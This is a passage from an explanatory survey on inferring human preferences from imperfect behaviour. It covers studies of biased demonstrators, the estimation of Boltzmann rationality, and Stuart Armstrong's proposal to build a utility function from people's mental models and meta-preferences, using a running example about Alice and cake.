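Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated several kinds of irrational person in random environments and a driving task. When the learner knew which kind it was watching, the irrationality sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped. When the learner always assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences were far worse. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one, or more.

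Hong and colleagues tested their more hopeful theorem on grids where a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some people underestimated this chance and took dangerous routes to the goal, while others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer place. The learner, which assumed neither bias, had to infer the value of the goal. Its error increased with the bias, but at most in proportion to the difference between the person's behaviour and the learner's model of it.

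Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, so a learner that modelled them as near-perfect pilots put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then mixed more and more of its behaviour into the learner's model of the human. The error in the pad's position shrank as the model improved, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the position.

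This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and each change moved its model directly towards the players' real behaviour. Researchers trying to improve a model of Alice don't know which changes would do that. Hong and colleagues also knew where the pad was, so they could check the learner's answer.

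## Learning a person's biases together with their preferences

A designer can't write down a correct human model, but without any assumptions about the person, behavior can't rule out any preferences. Some methods therefore assume a little about how people go wrong and estimate the rest from what they do. These methods differ mainly in what they assume, and what they would infer about someone like Alice depends largely on that assumption.

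### A detour that reveals a temptation

One way to learn both is to list the mistakes a person might make and use Bayes' rule to weigh them against each other. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their learner jointly infers how much someone likes each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, how noisy her choices are, whether and how she is inconsistent over time, and how steeply she discounts the future.

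The discounting is *hyperbolic*, so a reward $d$ steps away is multiplied by $1/(1+kd)$. Unlike the usual $\gamma^t$, this can make people change their minds as a reward gets close. Suppose a doughnut gives 6 units of pleasure on arrival and −4 a step later, for a total of 2. A vegetarian café gives 1 on arrival and 5 a step later, for a total of 6. With $k = 1$, someone eight steps from the café and six steps from the doughnut shop on the way values the café at 0.61 and the doughnut at 0.36, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the shop, she values the doughnut at 4 and the café, two steps further on, at only 1.6, so she goes in.

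Evans and colleagues call this walker *naive* because she plans as though her present preferences will last. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*, meaning she knows she would give in at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route is ten steps long, the café is still worth 0.51 to her at the start, more than the doughnut.

The detour would waste time for someone who never gives in to temptation, since the short route leads to the same café. A learner that allows for sophisticated planning can infer that Beth prefers the café overall and that doughnuts tempt her. It can also put rough limits on the strength of both the preference and the temptation. If she liked the café far more than doughnuts, she could have walked safely past the shop, and if she liked it much less, she would have gone straight for a doughnut. Other explanations remain, such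 as random wandering or a mistaken belief that a noodle shop along the way was open.

In another test, the learner was given three episodes in which someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 27 (54%) said she preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show much agreement with the model, but it does show that many of them weren't just counting visits. A separate experiment with 120 people supports the model better. Participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation both when she gave in and when she took the detour.

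The method works only if the person's real mistake is on the list of possible mistakes. It also makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted total as what Alice wants and the discounting as her mistake. If she began walking home the long way, the method would treat this as evidence that she wants to stop buying cake. Someone who thinks her wants are whatever she feels at the bakery door would have to interpret the detour differently.

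### Why a biased person can reveal more

The learner inferred something about doughnuts from Beth's weakness that it would not have inferred from a perfectly rational walker's route. Chan, Critch and Dragan show in *Human irrationality* that many biases can be informative in this way if the learner models them correctly.

In one of their grids, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a nearer square is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person walks around the hole to the 4 in both cases, so a learner can't tell from her route what the nearer square is worth. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer square only if it is worth 1. A learner that knows how short-sighted she is can tell the two cases apart by watching her.

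Random slips can help in the same way if the learner knows $\beta$. A perfect maximiser buys cake every evening whether it is worth 1, 2 or 3 more to her than walking on. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ buys it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively.

Chan and colleagues found the effect in a simulated driving task too. A driver wants to merge into the next lane, and the learner must infer which of four weights she puts on keeping up her speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so watching them removed almost none of the learner's uncertainty (0.004 out of 1.386, in natural-log units). Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Leaving the road is terrible driving, but watching these drivers removed half of the learner's uncertainty.

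These learners were given the person's bias in advance. In many of the simulations, knowing the kind of bias was enough, without its exact strength, and even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Their results are a reason to find out which biases people have, but they don't provide a way to do it.

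### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases without listing the possible ones in advance. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map of an environment and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. Training can adjust the network, the rewards or both until the policy matches what the person did.

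The first assumption is that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because someone who always does the worst thing by the opposite reward function is just as consistent. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The programmer has a set of tasks where both the person's behaviour and her reward function are known. Training first fits the planner to these tasks, then freezes it and fits the rewards in the remaining ones.
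- **The person is close to optimal.** Training first teaches the network to plan perfectly, using simulated data. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person, in the hope that the planner will stay near its starting point.

They tested both versions on six kinds of simulated person: a perfect planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and people who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. They simulated each kind with and without Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The learner was given 8,000 demonstrations on small grids, and the version with known rewards was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward an optimal planner obtained by planning with the inferred rewards.

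| Learner | All twelve | Perfect planner | Naive, no noise | Naive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
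| Planner and rewards learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact perfect planning, without a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But the network only approximates planning, which lowers its score. For a perfect planner, replacing the network with exact calculation raised the score from under 90% to 98.1%. Even for the naive discounter without noise, an exact calculation that ignored her bias did better than a network that had learned it. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the biases. That is right for people who make no random errors. With noise, the exact calculation did very badly because it assumed there was none, so an exact planner that allows for noise would be a fairer comparison.

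The row for learning from scratch illustrates the impossibility result. Without either of the extra assumptions, the learned rewards were worthless. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls and tested how well each learner predicted the perfect planner's next action. Although the learner that started from scratch had learned the worst rewards, its predictions were the most accurate. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner with the near-optimal start.

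In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, said he had begun the work believing that a superintelligent system would be a utility maximiser, so the main task was to give it the right utility function. He no longer agreed with this. He mostly accepted Filan's suggestion that the Boltzmann model is a sensible default when nobody knows what the biases are. A model needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann model does both. He still expected it to need more data than a correct model and to treat people's systematic mistakes as preferences.

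Shah couldn't say exactly what it means to plan "in the same way" in two environments. A planner with a separate rule for every environment is technically one planner, so the method relies on neural networks tending to learn something simpler. The original paper also acknowledges that people may have different biases in different activities.

Known rewards are also hard to find. Filan described a trick economists use, which is to pay people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one. If we assume that someone wants to win, we know how much more she wants two tickets than one. We could then learn how Alice plans when she plays for tickets, but this would help with the cake only if she plans the same way at the bakery door.

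### Estimating how far to trust each kind of answer

A more modest approach keeps the Boltzmann model and estimates only $\beta$. Researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 or another fixed value, although people are much more reliable at some tasks than at others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate it separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two courses of action, and decisions about when to stop a robot. They first ask the person to act on a reward function $r'$ that they have given her. If she makes choices $c_1,\dots,c_n$ from sets of options $C_1,\dots,C_n$, the estimate is

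$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\beta\,r'(c_i)-\ln\sum_{c\in C_i}\exp\big(\beta\,r'(c)\big)\right].$$

The learner then uses $\hat\beta$ to interpret her choices when it doesn't know the rewards. This assumes she is about as reliable when pursuing her own goals as when pursuing somebody else's.

Overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. If the person makes a choice whose reward is $\Delta$ below that of her best option, a learner with estimate $\hat\beta$ gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$ under her true reward function. When $\Delta = 1$, this bound is 0.37 for $\hat\beta = 1$ but only 0.00005 for $\hat\beta = 10$, so a learner that overestimates $\beta$ can nearly rule out her true reward function after one mistake. If she never makes a mistake, her true reward function fits her choices as well as any other, whatever the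 value of $\hat\beta$.

Fitting $\beta$ can also reduce the damage from biases that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted and also judged an experience by its best moment. On a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random, the learner's regret was 0.37 with $\beta$ set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$, and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes. The best $\beta$ for them varied with the reward function, so an estimate from one task transferred poorly to another.

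With any positive $\beta$, the learner still concludes that Alice is better off with cake. But if the calibration tasks contained similar temptations and she usually chose wrongly there too, the best-fitting $\beta$ would be zero. The learner would then conclude nothing from her purchases, which is considerably better than being certain of the wrong answer.

The value of $\beta$ also affects which question the learner should ask. In a demonstration, the person picks from everything she could do, while in a comparison she picks from two options. Ghosal and colleagues found that the demonstration is more informative only when she is fairly reliable. Suppose Alice either loves or hates chocolate, and a counter holds one very chocolatey cake, one cake with no chocolate, and twenty buns with slightly more or slightly less chocolate than usual. The right cake is worth 2 to her and the wrong one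 −2, while the buns are worth 0.2 or −0.2. With $\beta$ at 1, picking either cake shifts the odds that she loves chocolate rather than hates it by a factor of 55, while picking a bun shifts them by a factor of only 1.5. When she can choose from the whole counter, she picks a cake just 27% of the time. If the learner asks her to choose between the two cakes, it gets the more informative answer every time.

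With $\beta$ at 3, Alice picks one of the cakes 94% of the time without any prompting. Demonstrations then have the advantage if the learner doesn't know what to ask about. A comparison about chocolate is wasted if Alice cares about nuts instead, while her free choice from the counter could reveal either preference.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment depends on being able to get people to adopt a known reward function.

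### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and has taken route A for four days, although route B is shorter. If the learner knows that she just wants to get to work, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because her earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

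Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of to single choices. If $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ brings in on average, then

$$P(\pi)\propto\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big).$$

A person is likely to have a good policy, and she sticks to whichever one she has. After she has taken route A for four days, policies that take route A become much more probable, and the model predicts that she will take it again. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, this model predicted real players far better than the Boltzmann model did. It did about as well as imitation learning, which needed much more data.

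The method takes the reward function as known, and Laidlaw and Dragan only express the hope that it will improve reward inference. There is good reason to expect that it will, because a habit is weaker evidence than the same number of independent choices. Suppose the present-biased Alice, for whom buying cake is worth −1.2 but feels worth 1.4, buys it on 100 evenings in a row. If each evening is a separate Boltzmann choice, the evidence favours the wrong value, 1.4, by about $10^{54}$ to 1. If she made one such choice on the first evening and then repeated it out of habit, the odds are only 3.5 to 1. The learner would still favour the wrong value, but a remark from Alice about wanting to stop could easily reverse that.

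### People who are still learning

A person's policy can also change while the AI observes her, because she is finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. The recommender can observe only which films she watches, while she also knows how much she enjoys each one.

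They first assume only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. If her total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the recommender can guess that the best option is the one she chose last. Acting on these guesses gives a total regret of at most $1+f(T)$, only 1 more than the bound on hers. But no method can guarantee that its estimates of the rewards will improve. Someone who likes thrillers best and always picked them would have no regret, but the recommender couldn't tell from her choices whether she likes comedies nearly as much or can't stand them.

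The recommender can learn more under the stronger assumption that she always makes Boltzmann choices with a known $\beta$, based on estimates of her rewards that get closer to the truth over time. It can then pick the rewards that match how often she has chosen each option so far, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error in those rewards. They conjecture a similar guarantee for predicting her choices once she has finished learning.

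Early choices can distort the estimate for a long time. Suppose Alice is new to the street, buys cake on half of her first 100 evenings while she makes up her mind, and then buys it on 80% of evenings. With $\beta$ at 1, the learner should end up with a value of 1.39. Its estimate is 0.62 after 200 evenings, 1.21 after 1,000, and 1.37 after 10,000 (27 years).

Both guarantees depend on the person eventually learning what is good for her. Some economists make the same assumption about experienced consumers, and it fails for the same people. If Alice's present bias never fades, the method will infer from her later choices that she wants the cake.

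### Several imperfect people

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) limit the loss from people's mistakes without modeling the mistakes themselves. They assume that several people share a reward function and that someone can specify, for each person $k$, an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much she loses by not acting optimally. The learner keeps every reward function under which nobody's loss exceeds her limit. If the limits are correct, the learner never rules out the true reward function, and adding a person can shrink the set but not enlarge it.

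Suppose we scale the rewards for buying cake and walking on so that they add up to 1. Alice always buys cake, and someone declares that she loses at most 0.2 per evening by doing so. The reward for buying must then be at least 0.4. Her flatmate has the same preferences but always walks on, and loses at most 0.1, so the reward for buying can be at most 0.55. The learner doesn't need to assume that either of them chooses correctly, or know why they make mistakes.

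Kim and colleagues also limit how badly the remaining reward functions can mislead. Let $d_k$ record how often person $k$ takes each action in each state, discounted over time, and let $d^*$ be the same record for optimal behaviour. For every reward function that remains, optimal behaviour loses at most

$$\min_{w}\left\{\Big\lVert\sum_k w_k d_k-d^*\Big\rVert_1+\sum_k w_k\epsilon_k\right\},$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. The bound is small if some mixture of the people comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are tight. In some such cases, a maximum entropy method with a separate $\beta$ for each person stays wrong by a fixed amount, and so does a method that learns from a ranking of the demonstrators.

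A second theorem applies even if nobody is close to optimal, provided that for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one person's limit excludes it. This is demanding because each limit only caps how bad a person's behaviour can be, so the limits never exclude a reward function under which everyone in the data behaves perfectly.

What the learner can infer about Alice's preferences depends on the limit someone declares for how badly she chooses. A limit of 0 means that cake is at least as good for her as walking on, while a limit of 1 allows any answer. With limits of 0.2 for her and 0.1 for her flatmate, the learner still can't determine whether she should buy the cake. No one can work out the right limit from her behaviour, so whoever declares it has to judge how badly she is choosing before the learner begins.

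## Armstrong's proposal to build a utility function from mental models

Armstrong proposes to get around the impossibility result by using evidence that behaviour doesn't contain. In a 2019 research agenda, he suggests that an AI should look for people's preferences in their mental models, the simplified pictures of the world in which they imagine what might happen and judge it good or bad. The AI would then combine one person's preferences into a utility function, which scores whole worlds, including their pasts, by how much that person wants them.

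Armstrong explains the choice of mental models with a story about evolution, which he offers as inspiration, not accurate history. Baby turtles crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. They need no goals to do this, and the habit kills them near street lamps. An animal that plans is more flexible, but it has to imagine different outcomes and mark some as better than others. He treats these marks as the raw material of preferences.

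### Preferences about one thing at a time

A *partial preference* is a preference between situations that differ in one respect, with everything else held constant. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong gave the example of someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend than alone. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and the rest of the universe could change without affecting her judgement. Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels about it.

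Armstrong's first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, splits the variables that describe a world into foreground variables $y$, which the person is thinking about, and background variables $z$, which she isn't. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and the judgement that

$$(y^+,z)\;\text{is better than}\;(y^-,z)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

For Alice, $y^+$ could be having cake tonight and $y^-$ having none. But if $z$ can be anything, the definition also covers worlds where the cake is poisoned, which she never considered.

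The definition went through two revisions. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, Armstrong allowed any collection of comparisons between worlds, including ones that run in a circle. His example is someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast, which makes every city nicer than itself. A reader also pointed out that the post treated the comparisons as separate chains, but they don't form a chain if world 3 is better than both world 1 and world 2. Armstrong later marked the post as obsolete. He tried again in *Toy model piece 4 partial preferences re re visited*, starting from the observation that his first definition involves two sets of worlds, alike except for the thing the person cares about.

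All three versions avoid the impossibility result by using mental models, which can differ between people with the same policy, as with the two poker players who called the same bet for opposite reasons. If Alice is explained as a greedy planner, she wants whatever she does. But if she pictures a bad night's sleep and marks it as bad, then on Armstrong's definition she wants to sleep well, whatever she buys. This approach depends on the normative assumption that people want what their mental models mark as better. Armstrong states the assumption openly and says that nothing in the universe forces anyone to accept it. The approach also conflicts with any theory on which two people who always behave alike must have the same mental states.

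The assumption helps most when Alice has false beliefs. Armstrong's example is someone who wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The AI would record the wishes for happiness and respect, and would steer him away from the relationship if he were wrong. It would handle the cake case the same way if Alice were wrong about how cake affects her sleep.

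Weakness of will is harder to handle. At the bakery door, Alice's mental model rates cake as better, but at noon it rates a good night's sleep as better. Both judgements are partial preferences, and the definition doesn't give more weight to the calmer one. Her wish to stop buying cake is a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or how to weigh them. Armstrong's procedure for combining preferences has to resolve the conflict.

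### Finding out what a thought refers to

To find a partial preference in a brain, the AI must know which patterns of activity stand for cake, sleep or a friend. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes to test what a pattern stands for by checking what it helps predict. As he told the Future of Life Institute, if a pattern of neural firing refers to rabbits, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. A claim that a pattern stands for hunger is wrong if the pattern appears only when the person is having sex.

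Armstrong warns against overfitting when applying the test, because a researcher who is free to make the definition of an internal variable as complicated as he likes can find one that tracks almost anything. He also accepts that concepts have blurred edges. Within ordinary experience, a thought about "natural" food goes together with thoughts about health, tradition and clean rivers, so it doesn't matter much exactly which of these it refers to. Armstrong calls these associations the thought's web of connotations.

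Lucas Perry, the interviewer, asked whether there is any fact about where in the brain a preference lies. If not, mental models would be as hard to identify as preferences are. Armstrong disagreed, because the proposed meanings can be checked against the world. His answer is convincing for mental models of rabbits, but less so for wanting, because no object in the outside world corresponds to "better". A pattern that marks an outcome as "better" might look much like one that marks it as exciting or familiar. One could check whether the person pursues the things the pattern marks, but people sometimes pursue what they don't want, so this check requires an assumption about their planner.

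Armstrong partly concedes this. He expects researchers to put some of their own judgement into the interpretation, but thinks this does little harm because people interpret each other in such similar ways. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, his condensed version of the proposal, centres on this shared ability. An AI that infers wants from actions needs a human theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. People do this without effort and can't easily explain how, so Armstrong expects that they will have to build the ability into an AI deliberately, and that this will be very hard.

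Nobody can yet read mental models from a brain scan in the detail this requires. For now, the definition is useful mainly for deciding when to trust other evidence. What Alice tells a close friend when she has no reason to lie is a good guide to her mental model, but what she tells her doctor about cake may not be. Armstrong would give the AI a list of situations where people's statements mislead, and would also explain that these statements are errors because they differ from the speaker's mental model. The AI could then recognise new errors of the same kind, which it could not do from the list alone.

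### Asking without steering

At any moment, Alice has only a few mental models in mind, and she has never thought about most of the choices an AI will face. The AI could learn more by asking her, but its questions can create preferences she didn't already have.

Armstrong illustrates this in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* with a 1950 survey of Americans. Only 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the questions came in the opposite order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. Many people evidently had no settled view about communist journalists until they took the survey.

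Armstrong's procedure relies on *one-step hypotheticals*, brief questions about imagined situations that leave the person close to her normal state of mind. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, while a long story that builds sympathy for one side isn't. If a question sets off a chain of reasoning, the AI should treat the answer as several partial preferences joined by an argument and record them separately.

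Some preferences could reintroduce the long stories. Suppose Alice wants to believe any theory that sounds convincing after a long explanation. An AI that honoured this wish could talk her into almost anything. Armstrong therefore accepts conditional preferences only when a short stream of information can meet their conditions. He also wants to remove any incentive for the AI to influence the answers, since a system that maximises the utility function it is computing would benefit from making that function easy to satisfy.

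Short questions can also produce wrong answers. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes she will still want apples. If asked a one-step question about what she will want tomorrow, she will say apples. Armstrong calls this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over a period, although a longer period gives the AI, or anyone else, more time to change them.

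Armstrong gives less weight to answers about extreme situations. People can say what they would want if plants were conscious, but their concept of a plant was never meant for such a case. He would reduce the weight of such an answer even if the person felt very sure of it. If an extreme situation remains ambiguous, he gives it a slightly negative value, so that the AI avoids it unless there is a good reason not to.

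### Turning scattered judgements into one score

The next step is to group similar preferences and extend them beyond the situations the person had in mind. For example, the AI works out a more general preference for company from a wish to see tonight's film with a friend and other wishes about films and friends. It must then decide whether a friend who is present only in virtual reality counts as company. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a preference against violence and theft in every possible world.

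Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to do this, with its usual problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, didn't see how. He values the existence of good conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, and no clustering algorithm can settle the question. People handle such questions by doing philosophy, so he suggested trying to understand how they do it and then teaching an AI to do the same. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that machine learning couldn't solve it yet. His reply moves the problem to an earlier step without making it easier. His account of grounding works best within normal human experience, but Wei Dai was asking about systems far outside it.

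Once the preferences cover all the relevant worlds, the AI has to put them on a common scale. Armstrong's current choice, as he told the Future of Life Institute, is *mean-max normalisation*, in which the best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. If $v_i(x)$ is how well world $x$ does by preference $i$, $\bar v_i$ is the average over worlds, and $w_i$ is the weight, then

$$u_i(x)=\frac{v_i(x)-\bar v_i}{\max_{x'} v_i(x')-\bar v_i},\qquad U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

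Armstrong says that by default this sum wouldn't rank "I want to be thin" above "that's a delicious piece of cake". But many people have a meta-preference for their long-term wishes, which would give the wish to be thin more weight.

Suppose Alice can buy cake this evening, walk past the bakery and resist, or take a longer route home. The AI has found four partial preferences, whose weights are invented for this example. At noon she says that she wants to care more about sleep and less about taste, and the AI interprets this as doubling the weight on sleep and halving the weight on cake.

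| Partial preference | Weight | Buy cake | Walk past | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake rather than no cake | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sleeping well rather than badly | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Getting home early rather than late | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Not having to fight temptation | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **−3** | **0** |
| **Total after the meta-preference** | | **−3** | **0** | **3** |

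The meta-preference would lead the assistant to suggest the longer route instead of buying her cake, even though she buys cake every evening.

If the meta-preference multiplies the weight on sleep and divides the weight on cake by the same factor, the longer route scores higher only when that factor is above about 1.28. It seems unlikely that anything in Alice's head determines whether the factor is 1.2 or 1.5.

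The scaling also affects the result. If we add a second long route identical to the first and leave out the meta-preference, good sleep becomes more common among the options. The bad night after cake then falls further below the average, and its score drops from −2 to −3. Buying cake now totals 1 and each long route about 1.7. The extra route has reversed the ranking, although Alice cares no more about sleep than before. Armstrong's average would cover all possible worlds, so one extra route would hardly move it, but someone must still decide how much weight each world gets. He acknowledges finding no scaling method with all the formal properties he wanted, though he considers several methods acceptable.

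In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong argues that the AI should copy the way people trade off their preferences instead of fixing the exchange rates in advance. To learn these rates, it would have to consider Alice in situations where some of her preferences are more fully satisfied than they are now. She might, for example, care much less about one bad night after a week of good ones. Imagining people in situations very different from their current ones brings back the difficulty about extreme cases.

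Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, differently from preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, and by default he combines them with something close to a minimum. If Alice wants to be both disciplined and spontaneous, a sum would rate a perfect score on one and a terrible score on the other as highly as middling scores on both. A minimum ranks the middling scores higher, so she doesn't lose either trait.

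### When meta-preferences conflict

Meta-preferences can apply to other meta-preferences, so Armstrong arranges them in levels, and each one can change the weights only of preferences below it. A higher-level preference doesn't automatically outweigh a lower one, so a vague wish to live by a formal code need not override a deep love for a particular person. He leaves out preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to penalise all simple meta-preferences, which is itself a simple meta-preference. The AI first combines the preferences about how to combine preferences, and the result changes how it combines the rest. A person may ask for simple preferences to count for more, but she can't just demand that the final utility function be simple.

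A critic in *Partial solutions which likely do not work in the limit* objects that naive attempts of this kind only move the conflict up a level. Alice might settle into a disciplined life and endorse discipline, or into a spontaneous life and endorse spontaneity. Each pairing of a life with the values that endorse it is self-supporting, and people may have infinitely many such pairings. A reply there accepts this and says that many of the stable results are good but none is the single right one. Any process said to find a unique answer must favour that answer at some step. This is close to Armstrong's position, since he sets an initial method so that the process reaches an answer.

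People can also have terrible meta-preferences, such as a wish to stop caring about anyone outside their own group. In the discussion of *A theory of human values*, Armstrong responded to this worry by giving ordinary preferences more weight than meta-preferences. That would protect a kind person with a cruel ideology, but would do less for someone trying to overcome a cruel temperament. The procedure corrects false beliefs but not bad values, and Armstrong says that an evil person will end up with an evil utility function.

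### What Armstrong fixes and what he leaves to the process

Armstrong builds in only the distinctions that he thinks the process must get right. He separates preferences about the world from preferences about identity, and both from meta-preferences. He doesn't separate moral preferences from tastes, or selfish preferences from altruistic ones. If Alice thinks her moral views should outrank her appetite, her meta-preferences can rank them that way. Most people have never thought about how an AI should add up their preferences, so the people who design the process still influence the result. Armstrong wants designers to notice when they override people's views about how their preferences should be combined.

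Perry challenged this with Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that in AI research, methods that use more computation have generally beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Armstrong answered in the Future of Life Institute interview that the lesson applies where researchers can check the result. A chess program wins or loses, so they can discover whether a hand-made rule helps. There is no such test for a synthesis of someone's values, because anyone who had the right answer would already have solved the problem. For example, data can't determine how strongly the process should favour simple summaries of a person's preferences, so Armstrong sets this by hand. He sets it low because he fears that a simple summary would leave out things people care about.

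Armstrong relies on the person's own preferences to prevent most disasters. If an extension of Alice's views on pain and autonomy favoured killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would count against it. Because some fears are too general to fit the format, he also recommends that people, or an AI acting for them, check the finished utility function against a short list of criteria. The check comes last because he doesn't want designers to use it to slip in their own preferences.

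### The case for a utility function

Armstrong knows that human preferences are far from being a utility function, but he wants to construct one from them because it should be stable. Suppose someone would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for chocolate mousse. Eventually she will notice the cycle and stop, and which dessert she ends up with will depend on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects that people will become able to change their own minds much more directly, and that the same pressure will then push all their preferences towards consistency. He says some investment bankers have already trained themselves to maximise expected money within a certain range. He would rather construct something consistent now, from as many of a person's preferences as possible, than leave their survival to chance.

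Perry pointed out that this is itself a preference, and that someone might want her choices to depend on the order in which she meets things. Armstrong agreed, and said a utility function can represent that wish too, because it can score whole histories. It can also represent strict rule-following, by giving 1 to histories where the person breaks no rules and 0 to the rest. This generality weakens his first argument. If some utility function fits even a person who swaps desserts forever, having a utility function doesn't make anyone stable. Stability would have to come from choosing a particular kind of function and refusing to change it.

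A reader of the agenda raised a practical difficulty. Suppose we want a robot that accepts correction, and we can score how well a *decision process* does so. To use these scores in a machine that maximises a utility function over worlds, we must translate worlds into decision processes and then scores into utilities, and we could make a mistake in either translation.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment, arguing that they leave out the "thick" meaning of human values. Calling an act courageous or cruel, for instance, both describes and judges it, and a ranking of outcomes loses much of this. Armstrong's approach retains some of it, because his partial preferences use the person's own concepts and can include wishes such as being an honourable friend. But the final output is still a number for each world, and an AI can't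 recover what the friendship meant from that number alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Suppose Alice can't choose between a job abroad and staying near her mother, and a slightly higher salary abroad doesn't make the choice any easier. If the two lives had equal utility, the extra money would make her prefer the job. So no utility function can describe her attitude, and a procedure that adds up weights has to replace it with a ranking. Copying how she trades one value off against the other won't help if she has no such trade-off to copy. Armstrong would probably accept the replacement in order to get an answer, and for small decisions it may do her little harm. But for decisions that shape a life, the struggle to choose may be part of what she values.

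*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A good assistant could then have duties of honesty or restraint that don't come from its user's utility function. It wouldn't have to summarise Alice's preferences in a single formula, but it would still have to infer particular ones, such as whether she wants cake tonight.

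### Why adequate might be enough

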